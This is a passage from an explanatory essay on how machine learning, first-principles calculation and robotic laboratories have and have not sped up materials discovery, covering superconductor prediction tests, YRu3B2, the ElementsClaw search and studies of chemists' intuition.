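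The databases also contradict each other. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, 14 are below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest a filter that needs little computation. It selects targets that meet three criteria: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and calculated vibrations that would not destabilize the crystal. Eleven of their targets met all three. Eight of those eleven formed, counting known compounds and slightly different structures, and none of the other 23 targets did. The group devised the filter after seeing these results, so it needs to be tested on new targets before anyone relies on it.

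### What laboratories had made by late 2026

*From prediction to realization* reports that millions of stable structures had been predicted and several hundred had been made. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a figure of 2% for the share made from an earlier set of more than 50,000 predictions. These ratios show a backlog in synthesis, but they do not measure how often the predictions fail, because nobody has tried to make most of these compounds. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which people discover and make materials.

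Robots have done better when the task is to improve a fixed family of materials. PoLARIS, a robotic laboratory at North Carolina State University, makes lead-free, light-emitting nanoplatelets. It searches through ingredients, ratios, temperatures and reaction conditions, and StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that it produced a brighter product in half a day. PoLARIS both makes the material and measures the property that people want. But Milad Abolhasani, who leads the group, has told Chemistry World that hype has somewhat taken over the field.

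In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe the first generation of self-driving laboratories as confined to narrow areas and dependent on rules that people supply. Some newer work at national laboratories involves no samples. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced a team of AI agents that runs a complex simulation method from start to finish, which should help more researchers use the method.

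Several better-funded efforts are known mainly for their plans. Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with superconductors among its aims. Periodic Labs, a Californian company co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025 and also wants to find better superconductors. Lila Sciences in Massachusetts raised $235 million the same month for what it calls AI science factories. Useful evidence from these laboratories will be the kind that the A-Lab's critics demanded: X-ray data that outsiders can refit, and preferably a measured property.

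In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by one of its doctoral students. The paper's widely quoted claim that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI should therefore be ignored.

### Which of the four steps have become faster?

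Computer prediction and robotic laboratories have helped most with making materials. Software now supplies far more candidate materials than chemists can use, and a robot can run recipes day and night, at least for powders that are stable in air. However, the candidates vary in quality, and the robotic A-Lab could not regrind a sample between heatings, which is routine in an ordinary laboratory.

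Automated laboratories speed up measurement only for the properties they were built to measure. The A-Lab takes an X-ray pattern, which identifies a phase but does not show whether it superconducts, glows or stores lithium. If it had made magnesium diboride, it would have recorded a successful synthesis and moved on to the next target, and the compound's superconductivity would have remained unnoticed, as it had since 1953. PoLARIS does measure a useful property, but its designers chose that property in advance.

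People still notice most of the important details in the results. Outside chemists saw that a peak was missing from the diffraction pattern of Mg3NiO4, and one of them recognised the tantalum oxide. This is beginning to change for routine analysis. Di Gianluca and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude models run refinements under their instructions and search the literature, but checked the output against the data and chose the final structures themselves.

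The A-Lab and people share the work of pursuing a material. The A-Lab can try several recipes for a target without help, and it made six compounds this way after their first recipes failed. But people chose the targets and decided to reheat the samples from the two slow reactions.

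## Can models trained on known materials find exceptional ones?

GNoME and MatterGen learned from crystals that people had already made or calculated, and many of their proposals were close variants of known compounds. Such variants are often all an engineer needs. But the copper oxides changed superconductivity research because they were so unlike earlier superconductors, and a statistical model is most reliable for materials similar to those it was trained on. The usual tests hardly measure how well a model extrapolates to materials unlike those.

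### Testing a model on an unfamiliar family

Researchers usually test these models by cross-validation. They set aside a random part of their data, perhaps a tenth, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the measured values for the part set aside. They repeat this until every material has been set aside once. Models of superconductors do well when the test materials come from the same mix as the training data. *Machine learning modeling of superconducting critical temperature* (Stanev et al., 2017) used a database of more than 12,000 superconductors and reported an accuracy of about 92% in classifying materials outside the training set by their Tc.

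Part of that score comes from the many similar compounds in the data. According to *Recent advances in high-throughput superconductivity research* (2019), one compilation contains about 5,700 copper oxides (35% of the total) and 1,500 iron-based compounds (9%). If a random tenth of the compilation were held out for testing, the test set would include about 570 copper oxides, and more than 5,000 would remain in the training set. Many of these differ only in the amount of a dopant, so a model can often do well by matching a test compound to a nearly identical one it was trained on. *Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022) warns that cross-validation gives unrealistically high scores on data with such groups of similar compounds.

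A harder test holds out a whole group of similar materials at once. In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022), Pogue and colleagues compared the two tests on 16,304 materials, sorted into three classes by Tc (below 2 K, from 2 to 20 K, and above 20 K). When whole groups were held out, the model did much better on its training data than on the held-out group, which they call severe overfitting. Its accuracy also depended heavily on which group was held out.

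Even this test may be too easy. Physicists have no agreed classification of superconductors, so software has to form the groups, and a held-out group may still have close relatives in the training set, which a truly new family would not have.

The model was still useful, even though it extrapolated poorly. Pogue and colleagues used it to choose experiments, fed the results back into it and found a superconductor made of zirconium, indium and nickel, with a Tc of about 9 K. They also had to trace the superconducting signal to its source. Among their arc-melted samples, the signal was strongest in one that they had heated at 1,000 °C for five and a half days, which drove off some of the indium. Within that sample, it was comparatively strong in parts that looked shiny grey and gold.

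### Would a model have chosen the copper oxides in 1985?

The fairest historical test would give a model only what physicists knew at the end of 1985 and ask it which compounds to try next. *In Pursuit of the Exceptional* (Schrier, Norquist and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such a model would probably have missed the copper oxides. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies it cites used a cut-off date.

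In Stanev's work, a model trained on superconductors with a low Tc, most of them known before 1986, predicted a low Tc for every copper oxide. This result was almost inevitable because the model was a random forest, which cannot predict a Tc above the highest in its training data. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree groups materials by a series of questions about their composition and predicts the average Tc of the training materials in the same group. The forest then averages the trees' predictions. A forest trained on superconductors up to Nb3Ge, at 23.3 K, could not have predicted a Tc of 92 K for any material.

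In a search, a model's ranking of materials matters more than the temperatures it predicts. If a model had predicted that the copper oxides would superconduct up to only 20 K, but still ranked them near the top, someone might have made and cooled them. Schrier and colleagues describe a test by Meredig and colleagues that came closer to measuring ranking, in which models trained without copper oxides predicted that they would be below-average superconductors. This is stronger evidence than an underestimated temperature, because anyone who followed such a ranking would have tried other materials first.

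Matthias's rules would also have led people away from oxides. Bednorz and Müller did better by paying attention to two exceptions, oxides that superconducted at 13 K. A model that minimises its average error over thousands of alloys can get both oxides wrong with almost no increase in that error.

Models are much more useful once the data include a few members of a new family. Accounts differ on what Stanev's model proposed when trained on such data. Schrier and colleagues write that copper oxides made up the vast majority of its candidates, while Stanev and colleagues describe more than 30 oxides that were neither copper oxides nor iron-based. *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework* (2018) gives the number as 35 and notes that some resemble copper oxides in chemistry and structure. On any of these accounts, the model's search was partly confined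 to materials near the latest success, as chemists' searches were in 1987.

Ling and colleagues had their program choose the material whose Tc was most uncertain, instead of the one with the highest predicted Tc. It found high-Tc superconductors, including copper oxides, with about a third as many experiments as a random search would have needed. This is a sensible way to search beyond familiar kinds of material, but the program was choosing among materials whose Tc researchers had already measured. A chemist has to choose from a far larger set of compounds, most of which no one has made, and a model's predictions may be uncertain for nearly all of them.

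Schrier and colleagues also suggest that the models were built for the wrong property. A broader model of metallic conduction might have linked the older superconductors to the copper oxides, since chemists had already reported that some copper oxides conduct like metals. Bednorz made roughly this connection when he read the French paper. But the suggestion benefits from hindsight, because a great many compounds conduct like metals, including the one in the French paper, which does not superconduct.

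### The argument about exceptional materials

Schrier and colleagues call a material exceptional if its properties, composition or use fall outside those of earlier materials and it opens new science. They argue that present methods suit optimisation and will not find such materials. They compare the search to golf, where the hole is tiny but a golfer can read the slope of the green and reach it in a few strokes. Many successful applications of machine learning have a similar slope to follow, as Mittasch's search for an ammonia catalyst did. An exceptional material is more like a hole in a flat field, where a near miss looks the same as a wide one.

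They use a simple formula to separate what models and robots contribute. If each experiment has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N independent experiments is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the probability p that a sample succeeds is 1 in 10,000. A laboratory that makes 1,000 samples then has about a 10% chance of at least one success. A robot that makes ten times as many samples raises that chance to about 63%, and so does a model that makes each sample ten times as likely to succeed. But a model can also lower p. If it selects only experiments in a familiar family and the exceptional material is elsewhere, p is zero and making more samples does not help.

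Schrier and colleagues also discuss hardness. A superhard material has a Vickers hardness, measured by pressing a diamond point into the surface, of more than 40 gigapascals. Diamond reaches about 100 and cubic boron nitride about 60. Brgoch, one of those colleagues, and his co-workers trained a model on about 500 compositions and applied it to more than 60,000 known compounds. It predicted that about 0.1% of them (roughly 60) would be superhard under a light load and 0.01% (roughly six) under a heavier one. The model was accurate enough to guide the group's choice of materials to study, but one of these, Sc2OsB6, measured about 38 gigapascals, still far below diamond.

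Another approach to the same problem uses a model's errors on unusual materials to find candidates. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the description of a crystal and then reconstructs it, less accurately for unusual structures than for common ones. Researchers found that the error tends to be larger for superhard materials, which often have unusual bonding. A large error does not show that a crystal is hard, but it may make the crystal worth testing.

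Schrier and colleagues recommend judging models by how well they find extremes rather than by their average error. They also argue that when data are scarce, a rough idea of the right direction is more useful than an accurate prediction near known materials. Both points fit the history of the copper oxides, where a doubtful theory led researchers to a good region. Their claim that present methods will not produce transformative materials, however accurate they become, goes further than their evidence, because the retrospective tests cover one family of superconductors and mostly involve models trained on measured values of Tc.

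### What calculation from physics can reach

The best reply to this argument is that a model does not have to learn from measurements, because first-principles calculations can be applied to a compound that resembles nothing in a database. The high-pressure hydrides are the clearest success of this approach. *Machine-learning Guided Search for Phonon-mediated Superconductivity in Boron and Carbon Compounds* (Nepal and Wang, 2024) gives another example, the iron boride FeB4. Theorists predicted its superconductivity before experimenters confirmed it, although Matthias's rules would have ruled it out because it contains iron.

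For a conventional superconductor, the calculation finds the electron states, then the vibrations of the crystal, and then how strongly each vibration affects the electrons. A standard formula turns the results into a critical temperature:

Tc = (ω/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ))]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the attraction between electrons that the vibrations produce, and μ* is the remaining repulsion between them. The simple BCS formula combines attraction and repulsion in the single number NV. Researchers usually choose a value of μ* between 0.10 and 0.15 instead of calculating it.

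Nepal and Wang checked this method on 113 compounds of boron and carbon, 53 of them superconductors and 60 not. The calculated Tc was off by 2.21 K on average. A coarser, less computationally demanding calculation misclassified about a tenth of the compounds as superconducting or non-superconducting. An error of 2 K matters little for their boldest prediction, a Tc of at least 35 K for Ca5B3N6. For a compound with a predicted Tc of 2 K, the same error leaves it unclear whether the material superconducts at any temperature a typical laboratory can reach.

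To save computing time, Nepal and Wang trained neural networks on their first results, used them to choose which compounds to calculate next, and repeated the cycle until they had 417. But this brings back part of the original problem, because the networks are also less reliable for crystals unlike those they were trained on.

Physics-based calculations can therefore work for new compositions and structures, but only where the underlying theory holds. Schrier and colleagues point out that a model built around BCS theory would have hindered the discovery of the copper oxides. DFT also cannot directly calculate some properties, such as hardness, which depends on processes at scales far larger than the few atoms it can treat.

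### YRu3B2, a superconductor that chemists made in 1980

Ku and colleagues reported in 1980 that they had made YRu3B2 and found no superconductivity down to 1.2 K. The compound has the same kagome lattice of ruthenium as LaRu3Si2, which superconducts at about 7 K. In *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2 and Predictions of New Kagome Flat Band Superconductors* (2025), Deng, Jiang and colleagues screened compounds with this structure and the same 1:3:2 ratio of elements. They listed 3,063 within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull and predicted that 428 would superconduct above 1 K.

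The list included YRu3B2, with a predicted Tc of 6.8 K, but the 1980 measurement had already shown that any Tc had to be below 1.2 K. The list also included LaRu3B2, with a predicted Tc of 6.2 K. Ku and colleagues had tested a version of that compound with a tenth of the lanthanum missing and found no superconductivity down to 1.2 K. A literature search would have raised doubts about both predictions.

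Between December 2025 and February 2026, three groups reported superconductivity in YRu3B2 at 0.6 to 0.8 K. One of them, Albu Mustaf and colleagues, based mainly at Rice University in Texas, had repeated the calculation more carefully before publishing. They attribute the earlier calculated figure of 6.8 K to the coarse settings needed to screen thousands of compounds.

Their paper gives two conflicting sets of new predictions. The introduction gives 3.37 K for YRu3B2 and 1.88 K for LuRu3B2, the related compound that the screening had passed over. A later section gives 1.88 K for YRu3B2 and 3.27 K for LuRu3B2. The later figures are more believable because the calculated attraction λ is stronger in LuRu3B2 (0.561 against 0.477). They also match the order of the measured values, which are 0.95 K for LuRu3B2 and 0.81 K for YRu3B2. The later predictions of Tc are 2.3 times the measured value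 for YRu3B2 and 3.4 times for LuRu3B2.

The choice of μ* could account for much of the gap between the calculated and measured Tc. Albu Mustaf and colleagues used 0.10. Raising it to about 0.14, still within the usual range, brings the calculated Tc of YRu3B2 down to the measured value. LuRu3B2 would need about 0.17, which is outside that range.

*YRu3B2* (Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues, 2025) reports work at Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland and cites Nepal and Wang's prediction that the compound superconducts at 2.121 K. It also mentions two results from Ku and colleagues in 1980 that allow a much simpler estimate. They found that ThRu3B2, with thorium in place of yttrium, superconducts at 1.6 to 1.8 K, and that a half-and-half mixture of the two compounds does so at 1.4 to 1.5 K. A straight line through the midpoints of those ranges gives 1.2 K for pure YRu3B2.

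| Estimate or measurement for YRu3B2 | Tc (K) |
|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, screening | 6.8 |
| Nepal and Wang, as cited from Gdańsk | 2.1 |
| Albu Mustaf and colleagues, recalculated | 1.88 (3.37 in their introduction) |
| Straight line through the 1980 thorium results | about 1.2 |
| Measured in Texas | 0.81 |
| Measured in Tokyo | 0.71 |
| Measured in Gdańsk | 0.63 |

This line comes closer to the measurements than any of the calculations, although it rests on only two points and nobody seems to have drawn it in advance. It suggests that the 1980 experiment stopped just above the transition temperature. The three recent groups all had refrigerators that could cool samples to about 0.5 K or below. As with the French copper oxides, earlier researchers had measured the right property but had not cooled their samples far enough to see the transition.

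Superconductivity at 0.8 K is also a weak test of a prediction, because many non-magnetic metals superconduct when cooled far enough. Aluminium and zinc do so at about 1 K. Deng and colleagues had predicted that YRu3B2 would superconduct above 1 K, but it does not.

The rejection of LuRu3B2 suggests that filters meant to remove crystals that cannot exist may also remove some of the better superconductors. Some of the compound's calculated vibrations had imaginary frequencies, which occur when a small displacement of the atoms lowers the crystal's energy, so the atoms would tend to settle into a different arrangement. Screening studies usually discard such compounds. But a crystal close to this kind of instability has soft vibrations, which can couple strongly to electrons. Nepal and Wang found imaginary frequencies in about 146 of their compounds, and in 36 of these the unstable vibrations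 contributed substantially to the coupling. They had earlier shown that Y2C3, a known superconductor with a Tc of 18 K, gets much of its coupling from a wobble of paired carbon atoms that an ordinary calculation treats as unstable.

### How independent were the three groups?

Three laboratories separately made and measured YRu3B2, so there is little doubt that it superconducts. Their reasons for trying it were less independent. Albu Mustaf's team, which shares several members with Deng's, was following up its own screening. Winiarski and colleagues write that theoretical predictions and the kagome structure motivated them.

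The Tokyo group arrived at YRu3B2 by analogy with LaRu3Si2. In *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2*, Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues (2025) explain that they had sorted the crystals of this family by electronegativity and by how well the atoms fit together. Their scheme implied that the silicon compounds distort on cooling from high temperature and the boron compounds do not, so they looked for an undistorted relative of LaRu3Si2. They do not mention a predicted Tc for YRu3B2, although one appears in the tables of the study by Deng and colleagues, which they cite for its explanation of superconductivity in LaRu3Si2.

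Two of the groups had a prediction, and the third knew the study that contained one. The Tokyo group's reasoning would have been enough without a prediction, since a chemist could have followed the same analogy decades ago. The predictions added a reason to return to a compound that had already failed a test.

### ElementsClaw and the rhenium compounds

The largest recent search, described in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026), covered many more kinds of crystal. In its system, ElementsClaw, a language model searches the literature and decides when to run specialised prediction models, which derive from a network trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms. People gave the instructions, checked the literature search results and made the samples.

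ElementsClaw first screened about 72,000 known structures and found 1,524 with a predicted Tc above 4 K. A literature search, checked by hand, showed that 158 of these were known superconductors and 385 had failed to superconduct in tests. The search found no clear answer for the other 981. Among the candidates with a known answer, the share that were superconductors rose with predicted Tc, from 15.9% in the lowest range to 72.4% above 15 K. The search also turned up 66 superconductors that were missing from a standard database.

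Li and colleagues then used the 543 known answers to train a classifier. They applied it and the Tc model to 2.4 million crystals and obtained 68,000 candidates in 28 hours of processor time. They describe this as expanding the known space of superconductors by orders of magnitude, but selection by the models does not establish that a material superconducts. They present four new superconductors that they made and measured.

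| Compound | Measured Tc (K) | How ElementsClaw reached it | Closest known material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 | By replacing zirconium with scandium in a promising structure | ZrRe2, a superconductor |
| HfZrRe4 | 5.9 | By generating structures for mixtures of three metals | ZrRe2 and HfRe2, both superconductors |
| Zr4VRe7 | 3.5 | By finding a more stable structure for a GNoME prediction | ZrRe2, by composition |
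| Hf21Re25 | 2.5 | By finding it in a crystal database | The same compound, not known to superconduct |

Most of them are close to known compounds. In their formulas, Zr3ScRe8 is ZrRe2 with one zirconium atom in four replaced by scandium, and Zr4VRe7 is ZrRe2 with one rhenium atom in eight replaced by vanadium. *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* (2024) reports that ZrRe2 superconducts at 6.1 K. The best of the four improves on that by 0.4 K, whereas ElementsClaw had predicted a transition temperature above 9 K.

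HfZrRe4 is an equal mixture of HfRe2 and ZrRe2, two compounds that ElementsClaw had listed as known superconductors. Hafnium and zirconium are chemically very similar, so they readily replace each other in crystals. Li and colleagues also made mixtures with more zirconium and more hafnium, which superconduct at 5.9 and 5.7 K respectively. Such a small, smooth change would be expected if hafnium replaced zirconium at random. This raises the same question that chemists asked about the A-Lab's products, which is whether HfZrRe4 is an ordered compound or one point in a continuous series.

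Zr3ScRe8 and Zr4VRe7 may be distinct phases from ZrRe2 despite the equal proportions, because Li and colleagues assign them a different crystal symmetry. Fitting both structures to the X-ray data would be a good check. Hf21Re25 is the least ambiguous of the four, because chemists already knew the compound and the new result is its superconductivity. Magnesium diboride was also a known compound when its superconductivity was discovered, though its Tc is much higher.

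In two other experiments, the researchers tested the system's predictions. It had rejected HfZrRe as unstable, and their sample did separate into several phases. It had also predicted a high Tc for Zr2VRe3. The researchers made the compound, but only about 0.3% of the sample's volume showed a magnetic sign of superconductivity. They attribute this to the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which their training data did not capture. Matthias's warning about magnetism would have helped here, though it would have been wrong for the iron compounds.

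None of the superconductors from these searches has opened a new family the way La2−xBaxCuO4 and LaFePO did. YRu3B2, LuRu3B2 and the hafnium–zirconium compounds belong to groups already known to contain superconductors. Schrier and colleagues likewise treat the zirconium–indium–nickel compound as an example of what models can do once they have known cases to learn from. The hydrides did form a new family, but they came from Ashcroft's physical argument and first-principles calculation.

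The way ElementsClaw narrowed its search makes it unlikely to find superconductors like the copper oxides. When it mapped the 981 unresolved candidates by composition, those it classed as non-superconductors were mostly compounds containing elements such as oxygen and nitrogen, and it continued the search among the metals. In effect, it had learned to avoid oxygen, as Matthias advised. That worked well enough for rhenium alloys, as it had for niobium alloys. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the standard calculations behind their training data are inadequate for the copper-oxide and iron-based families.

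## Can a machine acquire a chemist's background understanding?

Bednorz and Müller worked on oxides despite Matthias's advice to avoid oxygen. They knew which oxides were exceptions to his rule and how to make others like them. In *Epilogue*, Hosono compares the search for high-temperature superconductors to an ocean voyage without a compass, on which researchers have to trust their "materials sense and/or intuition". If this sense is mostly stored experience, a machine might get it from records of other people's experiments, but chemists have never written some of that experience down.

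### What the understanding consists of

Part of a chemist's understanding is knowing which compounds resemble each other. Hosono could get from LaCuOS to LaFePO because he knew which elements could replace copper and sulphur while keeping the charges balanced. Chemists also have a sense of which recipes are likely to work and know what a normal product looks like. Laboratory skill is also part of their understanding, and it includes noticing things few people would think of as data. Scaff and Theuerer got a clue to the impurity in Ohl's silicon from the smell it gave off when they cut it.

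Published sources cover a chemist's background understanding unevenly. Databases of crystal structures contain much of what a chemist needs to draw analogies. Papers give recipes, but usually only the ones that worked. They seldom describe ordinary results, such as a manganese oxide that came out black, because few journals are interested in publishing them, and they hardly ever mention smells.

NCCR MARVEL's *Intuition and failure are valuable ingredients in chemical research* (2019) defines chemical intuition more narrowly, as the unwritten guidelines that chemists use to find the right synthesis conditions. It describes an attempt to measure this intuition for one metal–organic framework, HKUST-1. Chemists rarely report failed attempts, so the researchers used a robot to reconstruct a typical series of them, on the way to a sample with the highest surface area yet reported for that framework.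 They then used machine learning to estimate which conditions had mattered most. EPFL's *Intuition and failure are valuable ingredients in chemistry* compares this to a chemist's gut feeling. Someone who sees the result shift when the temperature changes slightly will concentrate on temperature. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, but a chemist who knows that three of the conditions hardly matter has only 125 to consider.

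### Failed reactions from old notebooks

Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania had kept records of its failed experiments in notebooks, and Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) used them to train a model in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from about ten years of work on vanadium selenites, which are crystals of vanadium, selenium and oxygen with an organic component. They described each reaction by nearly 300 properties. Their model was a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the successes and the failures in a space with one dimension for each property.

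The team then tried new combinations of ingredients. The model's conditions produced crystals in 89% of cases, compared with 78% for the chemists' predictions. Norquist told the magazine that chemists' intuition "is always incomplete".

Since the model's predictions came without explanations, the researchers summarised it as a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow. Polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts the charge in a molecule, was more important in the tree than they had expected. When the organic ingredient had a low polarisability, for example, success depended on the behaviour of sodium in the mixture. The tree shows what the model's predictions were based on, which may differ from the reason the crystals grow. Schrier and colleagues, two of whom worked on the Haverford study, later warned against mistaking an interpretable model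 for human understanding. The chemists still had to turn the branches of the tree into hypotheses and test them.

### A contest over crystals

Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, made a more direct comparison at the University of Glasgow. The target was a ring-shaped cluster about 31 ångströms across, containing 120 molybdenum and six cerium atoms. Two PhD students, an algorithm and a random search started from the same 89 experiments, some of which had produced crystals. In each of ten rounds, they chose ten new mixtures. A robot heated each mixture at 90 °C for half an hour, and the researchers checked for crystals the next day.

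The students had to find the range of conditions in which the cluster crystallises. To score a run, the researchers trained a separate model on its data and measured how often it correctly predicted whether a mixture would crystallise. The random search barely improved on the starting data.

Two years later, Duros, Grizou and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (2019). In each round, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments and a chemist picked 10.

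| Who chose the experiments | Crystals per 100 experiments, 2017 | Accuracy, 2017 | Accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting data only) | – | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| Students | 26 and 47 | 77.1% | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 27 and 32 | 82.4% | 71.8% |
| Chemist and algorithm together | – | – | 75.6% |

The student with 47 successes took small steps away from mixtures that already worked. Both students tended to give up on a direction after a few failures, whereas the algorithm jumped to where it predicted the edge of the crystal-forming region would be and continued after failures. It covered about six times as much of that region as the students did. The algorithm's approach was better for mapping the region, but a chemist who only needed crystals would have preferred the student's 47 successes.

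The contest also made little use of what chemists know, because the compound, the ingredients and the temperature were already chosen and the contestants could vary only the volumes of a few solutions. Even so, the chemists in the mixed teams had chemical reasons for their choices. Too little acid prevents the reduction that the cluster needs, too much reducing agent causes too much reduction, and too little molybdenum relative to cerium prevents the ring from forming.

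The mixed teams' advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Only three teams were tested, all on one compound. The 2019 scores are based on 989 experiments, which equals the 89 starting experiments plus nine runs of 100. The students' and algorithm's runs were therefore probably those of 2017, scored again on the pooled data. If so, a third of the new experiments in the pool came from the mixed teams, which may have helped their score.

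### The habits in published recipes

The Haverford chemists also asked whether popular choices were good ones. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, counted 5,010 published structures of metal oxides grown with organic molecules called amines. Seventy of the 415 amines accounted for 79% of the structures.

The researchers tested whether popular amines are popular because they work better. They chose 55 amines that cost about the same, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare or absent in the literature. They ran 548 reactions, about ten for each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random. Seventeen of the popular amines (63%) gave good crystals at least once, as did 21 of the others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that popular amines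 work better.

Chemists also chose reaction conditions out of habit. Over three years, three students in the laboratory had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all at pH 8, the pH used in the first published report. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH.

Jia and colleagues then trained one model on the students' reactions and another on the random ones, using the same 37 amines for both. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines.

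| | Trained on students' reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions it predicted | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a successful reaction | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so a rule that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on the students' reactions did little better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on the students' reactions predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 of them succeeded.

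The test favoured the random data somewhat, because the test reactions were also random. In a follow-up, each model picked out reactions that the other had rejected for two of the amines. On these reactions, the model trained on the students' work did better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. The design of the random reactions also relied on a good deal of chemical knowledge, since the researchers set limits on physical grounds and made values near the published recipe the most likely. Random choice mainly removed the habit of staying very close to that recipe.

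A model trained on the literature therefore learns chemists' habits along with their chemistry. A recipe may be missing from the literature because the reaction failed or because nobody tried it, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Schrier and colleagues note that programs for predicting organic reactions often return the most common reactions in their training data instead of the best ones. The A-Lab's recipe model also learned from published procedures and may well have a similar bias.

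Publishing failures, as Hosono's project did, would solve only part of this problem. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, proposes that laboratories share complete records, including the failed trials and unexplained observations that papers leave out. But the Haverford students' data already included their failures, and the model trained on that data did poorly because the students had hardly varied the conditions. A fuller record of the same experiments would have had the same gap.

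### Learning from an expert's labels

Another approach is to learn from one expert's judgement of many compounds. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, and her colleagues had found a simple ratio for picking out topological semimetals, in which two bands of electron states cross along a line. It applies to compounds containing a square net, a flat layer of atoms arranged in squares:

t = d_sq / d_nn

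The distance between neighbouring atoms in the net is d_sq, and the distance from the net to the nearest atom outside it is d_nn. In ZrSiS these are about 2.51 and 2.82 ångströms, so their ratio, t, is 0.89. When t is small, the net behaves almost like an isolated sheet. Theory then predicts that bands cross at the Fermi level if each atom in the net has six valence electrons. A threshold of about t = 0.96 best separated semimetals from ordinary compounds, but the two groups overlapped near t = 1.

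Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, compiled 879 square-net compounds. The experts labelled each one as a semimetal or not by comparing its electron bands with those of an ideal net, and described it by 12 features, including the two distances and the electronegativity of the net's atoms. The model assumes that similar compounds have similar labels, and learns how to measure the similarity:

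K(x, x′) = σ² exp[−½ (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)]

The lists x and x′ contain the features of two compounds, σ² sets the overall scale, and M is a matrix adjusted during training. A large entry in M for a pair of features suggests that their product or ratio is important.

Of the five pairs that stood out, one was d_sq and d_nn, so the model had recovered Schoop's ratio. Three others involved the electronegativity of the net's atoms. Liu and colleagues connected these with hypervalent bonds, which join more than two atoms and seem to break the rule that an atom ends up with eight valence electrons. Nobody had previously linked such bonds to topological semimetals. The new measures also revealed doubtful labels, and the researchers corrected 48 of them after new calculations.

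Recovering the ratio is limited evidence of background understanding, because twelve features make only 66 pairs and people who already knew the ratio had put both distances on the list. The link to hypervalent bonds is better evidence, because the experts had not been looking for it. The published version, *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for materials discovery* (Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2025), also reports that a model trained only on square-net compounds correctly classified topological insulators with the rock salt structure. But the experts had still chosen the compounds, features and property to study, and those choices required much of the expertise.

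### What language models contribute

Language models train on far more chemistry than any expert could read. In 2023 Schrier and colleagues cited evidence that models trained on reactions learn which atom in the ingredients becomes which atom in the product, so they seem to represent some real chemistry. General-purpose language models could also predict some properties of materials from a few examples. But reaction predictors could fail outside their training data, even on reactions from undergraduate textbooks.

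Several newer systems use a language model as one component. In ElementsClaw, the model searched the literature, and Di Gianluca's group used Claude to help interpret X-ray data. MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information* (2025) describes a system that combines measurements with insights from papers to plan experiments.

In *SPARC*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how a language model's advice affected predictions about materials. SPARC combines the predictions of up to 12 statistical models, giving more weight to those that best predict measurements left out of their training. They let GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, choose which of SPARC's statistical models and ways of describing materials to use. This raised R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, from 0.724 to 0.750 for the stability of alloy-oxide catalysts, but lowered it from 0.704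 to 0.684 for polymers that catalyse hydrogen production. Methods that relied on GPT alone did worse than SPARC on both tasks.

Feng and colleagues also added numerical descriptions of materials and molecules from networks trained earlier on other data. Every one they tried made the predictions worse, lowering R² by 11 to 18% for the catalysts and 28 to 37% for the polymers, probably because small data sets make it hard for a model to separate useful descriptors from useless ones. These are narrow tests of chemical knowledge, since choosing a statistical method requires much less of it than deciding what to do with an unfamiliar phase.

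SPARC compares measurements with the rest of the data, as a simple substitute for knowing what a normal result looks like. It flagged seven catalyst measurements as odd. When the researchers repeated them, the results changed by 76 millivolts on average, compared with 27 for eight unflagged measurements. Three large errors account for most of that difference, and the medians were close, at 36.3 millivolts for the flagged measurements and 32.5 for the unflagged ones.

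### Can records replace the bench?

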